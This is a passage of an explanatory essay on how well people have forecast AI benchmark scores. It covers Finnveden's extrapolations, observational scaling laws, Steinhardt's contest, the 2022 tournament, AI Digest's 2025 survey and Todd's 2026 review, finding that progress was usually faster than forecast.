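1. Rescale every score so that random guessing is 0 and the best achievable score, which Finnveden had to guess, is 1.
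2. Plot the scores against each model's prediction error on ordinary text, which falls smoothly as models grow.
3. Extend the scores with straight lines and S-curves, and use OpenAI's published formulas to work out how large a model each level of prediction error would require.

Finnveden trusted the S-curves more, but thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it. This was because the scores still lay close to a straight line, and fitting an S-curve to them meant assuming that progress would soon slow.

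Google's PaLM, published in 2022, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text, compared with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so PaLM took about eight times as much. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) added PaLM's scores to the chart, with S-curves fitted only to GPT-3's scores.

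| Category | PaLM compared with the S-curve |
|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | above |
| Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | on the curve |
| Completing passages, working out pronouns, factual questions | below |
| Average of all categories | on the curve |

Finnveden put little weight on the average because it counted every category equally, even though SuperGLUE is a much more robust test than the one on pronouns. Two years of better methods should also have put PaLM above a curve drawn through GPT-3, so the fact that it fell on the curve could mean that progress had been a little slower than expected. PaLM's horizontal position had to be estimated because Google had not reported the model's prediction error.

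A forecast like this one predicts the score of a model of a given size. To predict the score for a given year, a forecaster also has to guess how quickly companies will increase their spending on training and how much their methods will improve.

### Predicting one test from others

Finnveden's curves came from a single family of models. David Owen later fitted curves to public models from many developers. This gave him more data points, but some developers get much better results than others from the same computing power. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by making predictions from the models' scores on other tests instead of from computing power.

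They collected 77 models and eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Three summary numbers, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, captured about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. For any further task, they fitted

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the other Greek letters are constants estimated from the data.

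For the backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and held out the 30 trained with more. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Too many of the 47 models were nearly perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so the team cut the computation limit to a quarter for those tasks to make the prediction harder. The formula predicted the held-out scores accurately, with a much smaller mean squared error than predictions based on training computation. Even when fitted to models that did only slightly better than guessing, it could often predict where performance would jump.

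The team also published its fitted formulas in May 2024, before some of the models existed. By September, the team had 20 new models to test the formulas on. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, has 58 times as many parameters as Llama-2 7B, and the formulas still worked well. This is stronger evidence than the backtest because nobody can adjust a method to fit results that don't exist yet.

A second backtest used two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps. The formula predicted GPT-4's scores well from those of much weaker models. But the backtest held out only three scores, GPT-4's and Claude 2's on one collection and GPT-4's on the other, which is too few to say much about the typical error.

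The formula's main limitation for forecasters is that it requires the new model's scores on the standard tests. To predict how well Llama 3.1 405B would subtract, Ruan and colleagues first needed its scores on tests like MMLU. The method is therefore good at inferring a model's other abilities once the model exists, but predicting the abilities of next year's models requires a separate forecast of their standard test scores.

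### Averages and single tasks

Other attempts to predict scores on single tasks have been less successful. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how task scores change as prediction error falls. They found that the scores, after a suitable change of scale, lay close to a straight line in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

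That figure measures how well a line fits, not the error of a forecast. Some of the other 61% may follow a different but regular curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists several shapes researchers have found, including scores that fall as models get larger and scores that first fall and then rise. A forecaster who sees only the first half of a U-shaped curve would predict the wrong direction.

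*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites evidence that prediction error does track ability across models of different sizes and designs, provided they were trained on the same data. Commercial models rarely meet that condition because each company uses its own collection of text.

An average over many tasks is easier to predict partly because errors cancel, as they did when PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE and below it on factual questions. Suppose the forecast for each task typically misses by $s$ points, and any two misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical miss for the average of $n$ tasks is then

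$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The table shows the result when each single-task forecast typically misses by 20 points.

| Tasks in the average | Unrelated misses ($\rho = 0$) | Related misses ($\rho = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

Adding tasks to an average keeps shrinking the forecast error toward zero if the errors on individual tasks are unrelated, but soon stops helping if they are related. Averaging therefore reduces the error caused by the oddities of single tasks, but not the error caused by a new method that raises scores on all of them at once.

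Averaging also smooths out jumps. If ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, one task per year, their average rises by ten points a year. A forecaster can then predict the average well without knowing which task models will solve next.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create the MATH and MMLU tests, opened a contest to forecast the best scores on four tests. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probabilities for the scores in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in*.

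| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (small photographs altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both lay far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, so the forecasters had been overconfident as well as too low. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, made a separate forecast for Steinhardt without that limit, and gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

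The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, and the Hypermind forecasters expected it to rise to just over 50% by 2025. Before the results came in, Steinhardt thought they were too bold. A model reached that score three years early, on the day of the deadline for the 2022 forecast. If the result had come a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much more accurate. Any forecast of a record that moves in jumps carries this risk when it is scored.

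### Why low scores are the hardest to extend

MATH was hard to forecast because its score was about to enter the steep part of the curve. In 2021, the odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) were about 0.07. The forecast for 2022 implied they would double, but they rose almost 14-fold. The table shows how much the same error in predicted growth would matter at other starting scores.

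| Starting score | After a year, if the odds double | After a year, if they rise 14-fold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| 7% | 13% | 51% | 38 |
| 50% | 67% | 93% | 27 |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 4 |

A score of 7% is close to the worst starting point for a one-year forecast. Errors take longer to appear when the score starts at 1%, and a starting score of 90% leaves hardly any room for them. The growth rate is also least certain when a test is new. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that forecasters had only two kinds of result for MATH, from GPT-2 trained on the task and from GPT-3 given a few examples. Neither model used the later technique of solving problems step by step before answering.

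Finnveden had the same difficulty with ANLI, the test whose questions were written to fool machines. GPT-3's score had only just begun to rise, so Finnveden left ANLI out of the extrapolation. PaLM later made impressive gains on ANLI.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the June 2023 result on MATH was at the 41st percentile of a personal forecast Steinhardt made in July 2022, and the result on MMLU was at the 66th. A percentile of 41 means that Steinhardt had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so both results were close to the middle of the expected range. Two results are too few to show whether this was skill, but by then forecasters had seen how quickly scores could rise.

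### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A larger forecasting tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers.

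The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
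| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same models improved on all of them, so the table is closer to one large surprise about language models than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. Either way, the specialists were much less surprised.

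These forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general reluctance to believe in fast change therefore can't explain their low forecasts on AI.

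Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that extends the trend.

This result is encouraging for extrapolation, but it covers much more than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. A forecast of no change would have been very wrong on MATH, however.

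### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast that year's scores on five tests. The 421 people who replied were an unusual group, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that their median forecasts were fairly accurate. The last column of the table gives the error from assuming that scores would not change.

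| Test | Start | Forecast | Result | Forecast missed by | No change would have missed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 | 48 |
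| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 | 17 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. The result covers only five of the test's seven problems, and untested models might have scored higher. Some people forecast scores above 1.82, the highest average score the problems allow, so they had apparently not checked whether there was a maximum.

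The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model. The organisers added them several weeks after the survey opened, so some people forecast from lower numbers, such as 55% on SWE-bench Verified. That should have lowered the forecasts, but the median forecast for SWE-bench was too high.

The crowd's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which put the result close to the ceiling within a year. This was only slightly more accurate than assuming no change. Several forecasters had reasoned that companies were training hard for this test, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Faulty questions probably don't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are flawed, and the models it had run together solved 87% of all the questions, though each model still missed some that another could solve.

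The forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking, had the largest error. Instead of extrapolating from past scores, some respondents said that the test looked hard. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might bring unwelcome attention. Forecasts of the highest published score do have to account for what companies choose to publish, but the forecasters overestimated how much companies would withhold.

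People who expected human-level machines before 2030 gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey. The benchmark forecasts were more accurate than the revenue forecast. The median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

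### FrontierMath and the forecasts for 2026

FrontierMath's questions have answers that a computer can check. The best score was 2.0% when the AI Digest survey opened, about 41% a year later, and 94% by September 2026.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with Todd's own forecasts and those of superforecasters, specialists, the public and company leaders. Several of these forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

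| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

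Todd had been more optimistic than most people about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecast was even further off than his. By Todd's count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI specialists underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

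The 32% forecast was surprisingly low, given that the median respondent in the AI Digest survey had already predicted 40% for a year earlier. It was also only eight points above the score reported for o3 in late 2024. Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too low. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

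A better scale would have helped, but the forecast would still have depended on whether o3's result was counted. At the end of 2025, the latest score was 40.7%. The best score a year earlier was 24% with o3's result and 2.0% without it, so a line drawn between the two scores would have been much steeper if o3 was left out.

| Starting score | Forecast for September 2026 on the raw scale | Forecast on the logit scale |
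|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 70% | 91% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. A straight line on the logit scale starting from 2.0% comes close to this, but one starting from 24% falls almost 40 points short. The two starting scores are at most a few weeks apart, and the data available at the time didn't show which would give the better prediction. Progress on the logit scale was also much faster in 2026 than during the rise from 24% to 40.7% in 2025, so the close match may be partly luck.

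Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because answering FrontierMath's questions, which have known answers, might be much easier than finding something new.

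Not every forecast in Todd's review was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### Were the tests chosen because they were moving?

Forecasting contests may favour tests on which fast progress is likely. Finnveden noted that the GPT-3 tests were all "selected for being appropriately difficult for current language models". Contest organisers similarly have reason to choose tests with low scores and plenty of attention from developers, rather than tests such as MNIST, on which scores are already close to the maximum.

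This kind of selection explains why scores rose, but not by itself why they rose faster than people expected, because forecasters knew which tests the organisers had picked and could allow for that. Choosing which forecasts to discuss after seeing the results would distort the record more. Todd's review may have this problem. It is less likely in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey, because their organisers fixed the questions in advance.

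Those three exercises contain 13 of the test-result questions described above. Progress was faster than forecast on nine, slower on two, and within a few hundredths or a point of the forecast on the other two. MATH and MMLU each count twice, and the same few models drove most of the results, so 13 overstates the independent evidence. It is still fairly clear that progress was usually faster than forecast.

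The two shortfalls show where forecasters may not underestimate progress. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was already close to the maximum score, so a large error could only be an overestimate. On tests where scores start near zero, a forecast can be 40 points too low but hardly ever 40 points too high. Part of the tendency to underestimate progress therefore comes from asking forecasters mostly about tests with low scores.

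Adversarial CIFAR-10 is the more interesting exception because it had plenty of room for improvement. It measures how well a classifier withstands deliberate tampering, and the advances in language models that raised scores on MATH and MMLU did little for it. One test is weak evidence, but it suggests that forecasters underestimated what general language models would learn to do, not machine learning as a whole. In speech recognition, Fortner's pessimism in 2010 was wrong, and so were extrapolations from the years when error was falling fastest.
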